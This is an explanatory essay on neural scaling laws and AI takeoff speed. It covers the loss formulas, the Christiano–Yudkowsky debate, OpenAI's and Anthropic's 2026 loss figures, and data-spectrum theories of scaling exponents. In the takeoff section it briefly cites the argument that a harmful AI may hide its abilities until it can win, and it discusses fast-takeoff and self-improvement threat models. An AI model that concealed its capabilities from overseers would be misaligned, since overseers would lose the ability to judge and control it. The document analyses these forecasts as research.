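# Do neural scaling laws imply a slow, smooth AI takeoff, and does their smoothness carry over from text to other data?

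## What are scaling laws and takeoff, and how does the argument join them?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs. In language models, the error falls along a smooth curve as these three quantities grow, and the curve has held over many orders of magnitude. People who write about the future of AI usually call the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that transforms the world economy "takeoff". Forecasts of how long it will take range from hours to decades.

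Some writers argue from the smooth curve that because the error falls gradually, AI will improve gradually too, and there will be plenty of warning before anything drastic happens. Others reply that the curve mostly reflects the text the models learned from, and that a system learning from other data could improve quite differently. Much of this disagreement depends on what the laws measure.

### The loss formula

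A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If the actual next token had probability p, the error at that point is −ln p. The loss is the average of this error over a large body of text that the model has not seen before, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it one twentieth would have a loss of 3.0. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a fair draw among 20 tokens.

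Engineers can lower the loss by increasing the number of parameters, N (the network's adjustable numbers), or the number of training tokens, D. Either increase requires more compute, C, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20.2 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

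The best-known scaling law ties these quantities together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can know which name a novelist will give to the next character). A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks in the same way as D grows. Scaling can lower only these last two terms, which together are called the reducible loss.

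Each of the two shrinking terms is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If α = 1/3, for example, eight times as many parameters halve the size term, and another eightfold increase halves it again, from any starting point. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the term is a straight line. The exponent α sets the line's slope, and the coefficient A sets its height. Halving A reduces the size term as much as an eightfold increase in parameters would, at every scale, without changing the slope. Whether a change to a system alters the exponent or only the coefficient will matter a lot.

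The line is straight only after subtracting E. If E is 2 nats and the reducible loss goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 over a series of equal multiplications of the inputs, the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. But the total loss goes 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, falling by 17%, then 10%, then under 6%, so on logarithmic axes the law appears to be flattening out. *Leon Lang's Shortform* suggests that reports of scaling laws "bending" might be an artefact of this kind. The caution is fair, but it doesn't settle any particular case, because nobody can measure E directly. Researchers estimate it along with the other constants, and a wrong estimate can make a straight line look bent or a bent one look straight.

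A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a bigger network and more text. Minimising the loss subject to C = 6ND gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best run keeps the two shortfalls, A/N^α and B/D^β, in a constant ratio. N should therefore grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and the reducible loss then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The two power laws in size and data combine into a single power law in compute, provided that the laboratory splits its compute this way. People usually mean this curve when they say that "scaling works".

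### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked to new architectures for progress, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI helped change that in 2020 with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss of transformer language models follows power laws in parameters, data and compute. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. According to *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the two have roughly the same scaling exponent over a large range of parameter counts, and their losses differ only by a constant factor.

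Kaplan's team concluded that a laboratory with more compute should put most of the increase into a larger network. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in their 2022 paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the formula above. In their fits, α and β were close enough that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, they recommended about 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Chinchilla, the model they trained with roughly those numbers, outperformed Gopher.

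Later analyses attributed most of the disagreement to method. Kaplan's team had left one layer of the network out of its parameter count, had worked with smaller models, and had used a training schedule that worsened the results of the smallest ones. Besiroglu and colleagues have since argued that Hoffmann's constants are slightly off as well. The basic finding that loss falls smoothly still holds, but the law is a curve fitted to experimental points, and its constants depend on how carefully people ran the experiments. Within its range, it has been useful enough to plan by. OpenAI forecast aspects of GPT-4's performance from experiments that used 0.1% of the final model's compute.

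Strictly, a scaling law describes only a model's average error in predicting new samples of the same kind of data it trained on, so it doesn't describe takeoff.

### Slow and fast takeoff

The dispute about takeoff is older than the scaling laws. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions over decades and no single moment when everything changed. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, reaching superintelligence would take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made it testable in principle. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long summary of the debate, reports his prediction that world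 output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it does so within two.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. So "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is still faster than anything in economic history. He calls it slow because the economy visibly spends several years at the 19% stage before it reaches the 100% stage. "Slow" describes the shape of the rise, not when it begins. Christiano gives fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

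His argument is partly common sense. If people can build something remarkable at one date, they could probably have built a slightly less remarkable version a little earlier, and that version would already have been worth a lot. He also cites technologies such as ships, computers and chess programs, which improved along fairly regular curves.

Yudkowsky grants that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that they must have had much effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was nearly critical but still useless as a power source. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in computer Go. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow at its ordinary rate until an abrupt end,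 with no four-year doubling beforehand.

He also gives two practical reasons for doubting Christiano's test. Regulators can keep useful AI out of the economy for years, as in his example of self-driving cars, but a dangerous AI doesn't need anyone's permission. And an AI that intends harm has a motive to look weaker than it is until it can win. In both cases, output could stay flat while ability climbed. This seems right as a criticism of the measure, because world output depends on adoption as well as ability. Even if AI's abilities rise gradually, Christiano's four-year doubling may not occur.

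Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was never selecting for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. He expects AI companies, which do select for usefulness, to have found the easy gains already. Yudkowsky replies that human brains became general without anyone aiming at generality, so some small design changes must have very wide effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* concludes that the analogy deserves little weight. It also objects more broadly that both men rely on comparisons, such as likening AI to the steam engine or the atom bomb, and that there are enough precedents to support any view. Scaling laws surely appeal to people partly because they are based on measurements of AI itself.

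### Smooth, slow and predictable

Before using those measurements, it helps to pull apart three properties that people tend to run together.

A rise is smooth if it has no jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. For example, if a score had been rising by two points a year and a new system added twenty points at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The measure takes some judgment, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend, and a jump on one metric may not show up on another. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. AI Impacts finds no argument for a large jump near AGI convincing enough to raise the odds of one above the very low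 base rate for technologies in general, though it considers the question open.

Slowness is about the rate of growth, and smooth growth can be arbitrarily fast. A quantity that doubles every week, for example, has no jumps. A more extreme example is the equation dx/dt = x², which Christiano has used as a picture of AI progress. Its solution, x = 1/(T − t), is continuous until it goes to infinity at the finite time T. If time is measured in years, x is 0.1 ten years before T, 1 a year before, and 100 about four days before.

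Predictability is a separate matter of what an observer can know in advance. If a company announces that in March it will switch on a data centre ten times the size of its last one, the jump in compute is predictable but not smooth. A smooth curve can also be unpredictable, if it bends gently at a point that no earlier data revealed.

Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one plots. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 leaves society unrecognisable. The IQ stays on the same trend throughout, but the later year would feel like an explosion to the people living through it.

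Scaling laws are good evidence that loss is a smooth function of compute, and fairly good evidence that one can predict it some distance ahead. They provide no evidence about whether takeoff will be slow, because the formula includes N and D but not time.

### The exchange under Kosoy's review

A comment thread under a review by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, contains both the argument from scaling laws to takeoff and the main reply to it. Her review is of an essay in which Christiano lists his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Kosoy leans towards a fairly fast takeoff, because she thinks current AI lacks several key algorithmic properties that will arrive in sudden bursts, and because a design built for self-improvement might overtake an ordinary one.

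One commenter objected that the discussion was mixing two questions. The commenter expects gradual improvement up to AGI, here meaning AI that can do research autonomously, and thinks a jump to superintelligence within months would then be technically possible, for unrelated reasons. Before AGI, different architectures share much the same scaling laws, and progress along those laws needs hardware and investment, which change slowly, so nothing would cause a sudden leap. After AGI, the researchers are themselves machines that think much faster than people, so they can get far more out of existing hardware. The commenter allowed that progress could still jump before AGI if someone found a way to generate much better training data, for instance through self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself.

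A critic started from almost the same premise but denied that scaling laws imply slow takeoff. If the details of the architecture hardly matter, the critic argued, then the laws must depend on the data distribution, meaning which patterns occur in the training material and how often. A smooth, slow curve on text then gives no reason to expect one in other domains, in other situations or over longer horizons, and "we should mostly expect this not to be the case". The critic also warned against reading "architecture" too broadly. Experiments suggest that it makes little difference whether one uses a transformer or some rival network, but the critic thinks people slide from this, without noticing, to the unsupported claim that it makes little difference how the whole system learns and acts.

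Others in the thread doubted the shared starting point. They pointed out that different network designs don't follow a single curve, so a new design might beat transformers by as much as transformers beat their predecessors. The gradualist answered that the gaps between designs look like fixed multipliers on compute, with about a sixfold range across five designs in one comparison.

So both sides hold that architecture matters little. The gradualist concludes that no new network will cause a jump, while the critic concludes that everything depends on the data, which can change. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) defends a careful version of the critic's premise. It argues that, given a sufficiently universal architecture, the dataset mainly determines the general shape of a scaling law, while the specific coefficients depend on the dataset and model together.

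Even if that is true, the critic concludes more than the argument supports. If the curve depends on the data, smoothness on text doesn't guarantee smoothness elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that we should expect roughness there. Other data might give an equally smooth curve with a different exponent, and we would have to look at that data to rule this out. The critic also argues against a stronger claim than the gradualist made. The gradualist never said that takeoff as a whole would be slow, and allowed for a leap at the end.

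### The inference in five premises

Written out so that nothing is left implicit, the argument from scaling laws to gradual takeoff needs all of the following:

1. Loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase.
2. Those inputs grow steadily over the years.
3. Ability tracks loss, so that a smooth fall in error gives a smooth rise in what the system can do.
4. The same pattern holds in domains other than text, and for ways of training other than predicting the next token.
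5. AI's own output does not speed up the growth of its inputs.

If all five hold, AI's abilities rise without jumps. Showing that the rise is also slow requires numbers for how steep the curve is, how fast the inputs grow and how much ability each drop in loss adds. If any of the five is false, the argument fails, but that alone would not make takeoff fast. Christiano's case for slow takeoff would be unaffected, because he published it two years before Kaplan's paper and based it on economic history and common sense.

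The work of Kaplan and Hoffmann directly supports only the premise that loss falls smoothly. People often assume the other premises without stating them. In a deep-learning lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker says that with a law for how performance changes with the number of data points, "we can know how well the models will perform next year". That holds only if we also know how many data points we will have next year, which is the premise about steady inputs. *The Scaling Paradox* introduces scaling laws as relationships that govern how AI *capabilities* improve with parameters, compute or data. This natural wording makes the link between loss and ability part of the definition.

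The people in the debate reject different premises on the list. The critic in the thread disputes the extension to other domains. Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a near-critical pile to dispute the link between loss and ability, since a small change in the underlying quantity may push a system past a threshold where its usefulness changes completely. The gradualist commenter accepts every premise until AGI arrives, then rejects the last one, that AI does not accelerate its own inputs.

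Yudkowsky rejects that last premise too, using the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the doublings to continue on schedule even after superintelligence. In a partly hypothetical exchange with him, Yudkowsky asks whether minds that run a million times faster than ours, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. That interval depended partly on how much human thinking went into the problem, and if AI supplies the thinking, the same relation between effort and progress implies a much shorter one. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should itself be gradual. He still expects runaway growth, so even he, the leading gradualist, does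 not hold the premise that would keep the rise slow to the end.

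## Does a power law in compute mean slow progress over the years?

According to Forethought, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25. Each step from one model to the next multiplied the compute by roughly 70, so the two steps are the same size on a scaling law. But the first took about fifteen months and the second almost three years.

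A scaling law gives loss as a function of an input such as compute. Predicting the pace of progress also requires knowing how quickly that input grows over time, which depends on budgets, chip factories and research. The law would be the same whether a laboratory increased the input over a year or a century.

### From compute to calendar time

If a laboratory splits its compute well between network size and text, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where the compute exponent γ is αβ/(α+β). Extra compute has to be shared between a bigger network and more text, so γ is smaller than either α or β (1/γ = 1/α + 1/β). Hoffmann's published fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes γ about 0.154. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues prefer make it about 0.18. A proposed theoretical value of one sixth, discussed later, lies between the two.

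If compute grows by a factor of g every year, the reducible loss after t years is its starting value times g^(−γt). A power law in compute therefore becomes exponential decay over time. With g = 5, 5^(−0.154) = 0.78 of the reducible loss remains after a year, a cut of about 22%. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as productive every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the yearly cut is about 34%.

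| Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly cut in reducible loss | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (doubling every two years) | 5% | 13 |
| 3x | 16% | 4.1 |
| 5x | 22% | 2.8 |
| 12x | 32% | 1.8 |
| 15x | 34% | 1.7 |
| 100x | 51% | 1.0 |

All six rows follow from the same power law with the same exponent, so halving the reducible loss always takes about 91 times the effective compute. If g itself rose from year to year, the reducible loss would fall faster than exponentially over time, but a plot of it against effective compute would still follow the same power law.

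These percentages apply only to the reducible loss. Hoffmann's fit puts Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.94 nats, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.25 reducible. A year of progress that cuts the reducible loss by 22% therefore cuts the total by about 0.05 nats, or under 3%, so it can look fast or negligible depending on which percentage is used.

### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on AI models, is the usual source for the growth rates. In January 2025, Forethought cited its estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Rates of fivefold for training compute and fifteenfold for effective compute are a little higher, but because the exponent is small, they only change the result from 32% a year to 34%.

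How much of the progress came from compute and how much from algorithms is less certain. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* both covered the disclosure. 10^26 FLOP is only five times GPT-4's compute. If compute had grown fourfold a year for the three and a half years after GPT-4, it would have reached about 128 times GPT-4's, or 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The figure is Anthropic's own, and other companies may have used much more compute, but some of the best models of 2026 were evidently far below the old compute trend.

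Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much less informative measure of a model than its loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for successful output) all use it. Most of that compute is not included in the FLOP count of a single training run.

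METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reached a compatible result in an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR found that test performance had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress may be too low. In the discussion under *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant finds a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score reasonable, or maybe slightly high. They think such figures overstate algorithmic progress, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks, but agree that 3x is too low. These figures measure the cost of matching a score that someone has already reached, and they include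 gains from training after the text-prediction stage, so they can't go directly into the loss formula. If pretraining efficiency did rise 16-fold a year, the reducible loss would fall by about 35% a year even with no growth in compute.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people have misread the straight lines on scaling-law plots. Kaplan's 2020 paper gives loss as proportional to compute to the power −0.050. In an essay that Forethought released, Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 nats therefore takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow this fast.

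In his view, algorithmic progress doesn't improve the exponent. It cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, which lowers the coefficient, but the next halving still takes a million times as much compute as the last. He similarly complains that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, rises in a straight line on competition mathematics only because the chart plots compute on a logarithmic axis.

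The paradox is that scaling has succeeded so well despite such poor returns. Ord resolves most of it by separating progress per year from progress per unit of resources. A million is about 4^10, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the millionfold increase needed for a halving takes about ten years. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, it takes about five and a half. Progress per year has been impressive because companies were able to raise their spending so quickly, and Ord counts that growth in spending as a cost rather than a benefit.

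The arithmetic is right, but I doubt the million-fold figure measures anything very fundamental. Kaplan's fit has no term for irreducible loss. Hoffmann's does, and that constant floor bends the curve on logarithmic axes. Ord takes this bend as a sign that the scaling is even worse than a power law, but the floor alone explains it. In Hoffmann's formula, 1.69 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats of loss are irreducible, so no amount of compute can halve the total. Halving the reducible part takes 91 times as much compute. The choice of unit also matters, because going from 6 nats to 3 cuts perplexity from about 400 to about 20, which few people would describe as merely doubling the model's accuracy.

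Ord gives a more practical reply, that a small reduction in loss may be worth a great deal. A rich company could afford even training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the result might be a system that could replace more than half of human labour. If revenue rises steeply enough with quality, the income from each model can pay for the next. The exponent doesn't determine how much a drop in loss improves a model's abilities.

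A more efficient way of learning could make AI abilities jump suddenly, which is a problem for gradualists. People learn without reading an internet's worth of text, so methods much more efficient than today's must be possible. Ord suggests that someone may eventually find a method with much better returns to scale and run it on data centres that the industry has built up steadily over years for the current one.

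### OpenAI's loss by date

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how fast the loss of commercial models was falling. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover OpenAI's base models, which have been trained only to predict text, from GPT-3.5 onwards. They show log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed sample of internal code that OpenAI kept out of the training data.

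| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the released models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in about five years at the old rate.

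Actual progress has been less regular than "slow, then fast" suggests. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Over calendar time, OpenAI's loss therefore dropped, levelled off and then fell steeply. This pattern is compatible with a smooth law in effective compute, but it shows why it is hard to predict dates from such a law.

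Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, and says he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful design contributions to its latest models.

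gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. The steep slope would then be a temporary period of catching up.

Anthropic's losses lend that some support. Kaplan (2026) published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. 机器之心 reports them as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Anthropic measured loss differently, so the levels can't be compared with OpenAI's. But the yearly fall grew from about 0.018 up to early 2025 to about 0.043 after April 2026, a factor of 2.4, compared with 7 for OpenAI. Anthropic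 seems to have sped up as well, without such a long flat period beforehand. The comparison is rough, since it rests on a few points and the last is for an unreleased model.

The plateau may also be a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the plot corrects for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the plateau could hide some real improvement. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is split. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its score of 0.819 on the same code is directly comparable.

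The unknown irreducible loss is a bigger obstacle to converting the series into effective compute. Suppose Hoffmann's exponent applied to this code, which nobody has shown. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.732 would then take about 4 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss were zero, and about 230 times as much if it were 0.6. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the irreducible loss, and expects progress to look slower near it even though smaller gains there correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

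Pachocki published this to slow AI progress down. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. At a rate of 0.156 nats a year, the unreleased model is about two to four months from that range.

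Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. According to 机器之心's summary, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished models. I think he is right about the limit, but none of his objections makes loss less useful for seeing whether pretraining has sped up.

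### What could end the growth

In November 2026 a panel of twelve experts led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third AI100 report, part of a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thinks scaling drove the main advances since 2021 but is now reaching its limits, because new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning.

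A shortage of text could slow progress. With Hoffmann's exponents, the optimal D grows as C^0.55, so if compute grows fivefold each year, training needs about 2.4 times as much text each year, or 14 times as much after three years. People don't write that fast. If D stops growing, the data term B/D^β stays constant, and the loss levels off at E + B/D^β however large the network becomes. The curve would bend without any jump, and a fit to earlier runs with ample data would not predict the bend. Synthetic data and methods that learn more from each token can postpone this, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

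Money is a simpler constraint. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, the compute used per run grows fivefold a year, and chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar each year. In five years, a run would cost about $580 billion. Only a company with enormous revenue could pay for that, and the AI100 panel judges that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel also says that investment in data centres and chips is straining energy and freshwater supplies. Local opposition is growing too. Constantin reports that US voters had just rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

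Twelve days after the panel reported, OpenAI published the steepest fall in loss in its series. That counts against any claim that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's mention of compute investment suggests that more compute was still helping. But the panel's claim was about inputs, so a plot of loss against date can't refute it. Anthropic's runs below 10^26 FLOP are what one would expect if better algorithms were replacing size as the main source of progress. The panel may well be right that the old way of growing is reaching its limits, but that wouldn't mean progress is slowing.

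In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR observed no bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the reducible loss would fall by 16% a year instead of 34%, about half as fast. This estimate may be optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If compute for these experiments stopped growing too, algorithms would improve more slowly.

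Companies can also choose to slow down. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Anthropic had said earlier, in a filing for its stock-market listing quoted by thezvi, that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

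## Why would the data, rather than the network, set the shape of the curve?

The critic in the thread under Kosoy's review argued that if the details of the network hardly matter, the data must set the curve. Several theories now give a more direct reason to think so. Their mathematics differs, but most of them describe natural data as having a few patterns that matter a great deal and a very long tail of patterns that each matter a little. Networks learn the important patterns first, so each further increase in size or data brings a smaller improvement. On this view, the shape of the loss curve depends mostly on how quickly the patterns decline in importance.

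### A long tail in the data

A computer stores a small colour photograph as a list of numbers. Across a collection of photographs, these numbers vary together, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark at the same time. A covariance matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. From it, one can calculate a set of uncorrelated directions of variation and rank them by how much variation each accounts for, which is called the direction's eigenvalue. The ranked list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. In photographs, the top-ranked direction is roughly overall brightness, and later ones correspond to increasingly fine detail.

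In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted the spectra of two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and WikiText. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs 32 pixels square, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, whose tokens they converted into lists of 768 numbers. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, both spectra follow a power law for a few orders of magnitude, with the ith eigenvalue proportional to i^−(1+a) for some positive a. Neither spectrum has a gap separating signal from noise, so learning one more direction always helps a little.

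Suppose that a model has captured only the n directions with the largest eigenvalues, and that each missing direction adds an error proportional to its eigenvalue. The remaining error is then proportional to the sum of i^−(1+a) over every i above n, which is close to (n^−a)/a. So a power law with exponent 1+a in the data becomes a power law with exponent a in the loss. Maloney and colleagues call this "power-law in, power-law out".

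A model would learn the largest directions first because of how engineers train it. They use gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error. In linear regression, the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt) over training time t, so a direction with a hundredth of the variation takes a hundred times as long to learn. Linear networks behave in much the same way. Ordinary non-linear networks plausibly do too, but this has not been proven.

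Maloney and colleagues simplified the network so that they could solve it exactly. They generated data with a power-law spectrum in a large hidden space, used a random linear map to turn each example into a smaller set of features, and fitted only the last step, from the features to the answer. The loss falls as a power law in the number of features or the number of examples until the other becomes the limiting factor, as Kaplan's team found for language models.

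Real networks start from the raw data instead of the hidden space, and a linear map isn't enough for raw data. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so no linear transformation can extract more than 3,072 independent directions. When Maloney and colleagues passed the images through a layer of random non-linear units, the power law in the spectrum continued past that point, as long as there were enough units and training examples. This suggests that the data determine the curve's form, while the network determines how far it extends. But the network also has some effect on the form, because the non-linear layer made the spectrum's exponent slightly smaller. Maloney and colleagues conjecture that better architectures preserve the data's power law more closely, which would give architecture some influence over the slope.

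In their model, purely random data produce no scaling law. Structured data produce one only while they have more hidden dimensions than the network has features or training examples. Beyond that point, the power law in the data ends and the loss levels off. Where this would happen for text is an open question. Unlike real networks, theirs never learns its own features, so the solution proves that data can set the curve but doesn't show whether they do in GPT-4.

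*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) works out when the data should affect the exponent. If researchers fix the size of the network and add ever more data, or fix the data and widen the network, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the dataset or architecture. The much smaller exponents of language models belong to another regime, in which one resource is so plentiful that only the other limits the loss. There, Bahri and colleagues derive the same rule as above, with eigenvalues falling as i^−(1+a) and loss falling with exponent a. In their image experiments, switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponent considerably. Merging the labels into broader classes did not, so the images seem to have mattered more than the classification task.

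### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give a more geometric account. Natural data fill only a small part of the space they could occupy. Most grids of random pixels look like static, and those that look like photographs lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The manifold's dimension, d, is roughly the number of independent ways an example can vary that matter to the task.

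Suppose a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N cells and makes a simple approximation within each. Filling a d-dimensional manifold takes about s^−d cells with sides of length s, so s ≈ N^(−1/d). Networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are piecewise linear, and a straight line across a cell differs from a smooth curve by about s². The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as s⁴, or N^(−4/d), which makes the exponent about 4/d.

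A high dimension makes progress slow and smooth. To halve the width of the cells, a network needs 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many for d = 4 but about a million times for d = 20. When d is high, the network can grow by several orders of magnitude while its resolution barely changes, so the loss falls gradually. This account would also explain why transformers and LSTMs have such similar exponents, since networks trained on the same text would be dividing up manifolds of about the same dimension.

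Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The dimension they measured was almost exactly four divided by the exponent. The theory fits language less well. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. The theory allows this, because four divided by the dimension is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, and the loss can fall faster if the data have some simplifying structure. But a dimension of 90 guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044, a bound too loose to be much use as a prediction. Bahri and colleagues also found the relationship less clear on standard image datasets than on artificial ones.

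The curve could bend if the manifold were shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others. Small networks would improve by dividing up only the broad directions. Once the cells were as small as the pancake is thick, further improvement would require dividing the thin directions too, so d would rise and the exponent would fall. The earlier part of the curve would show no sign of this.

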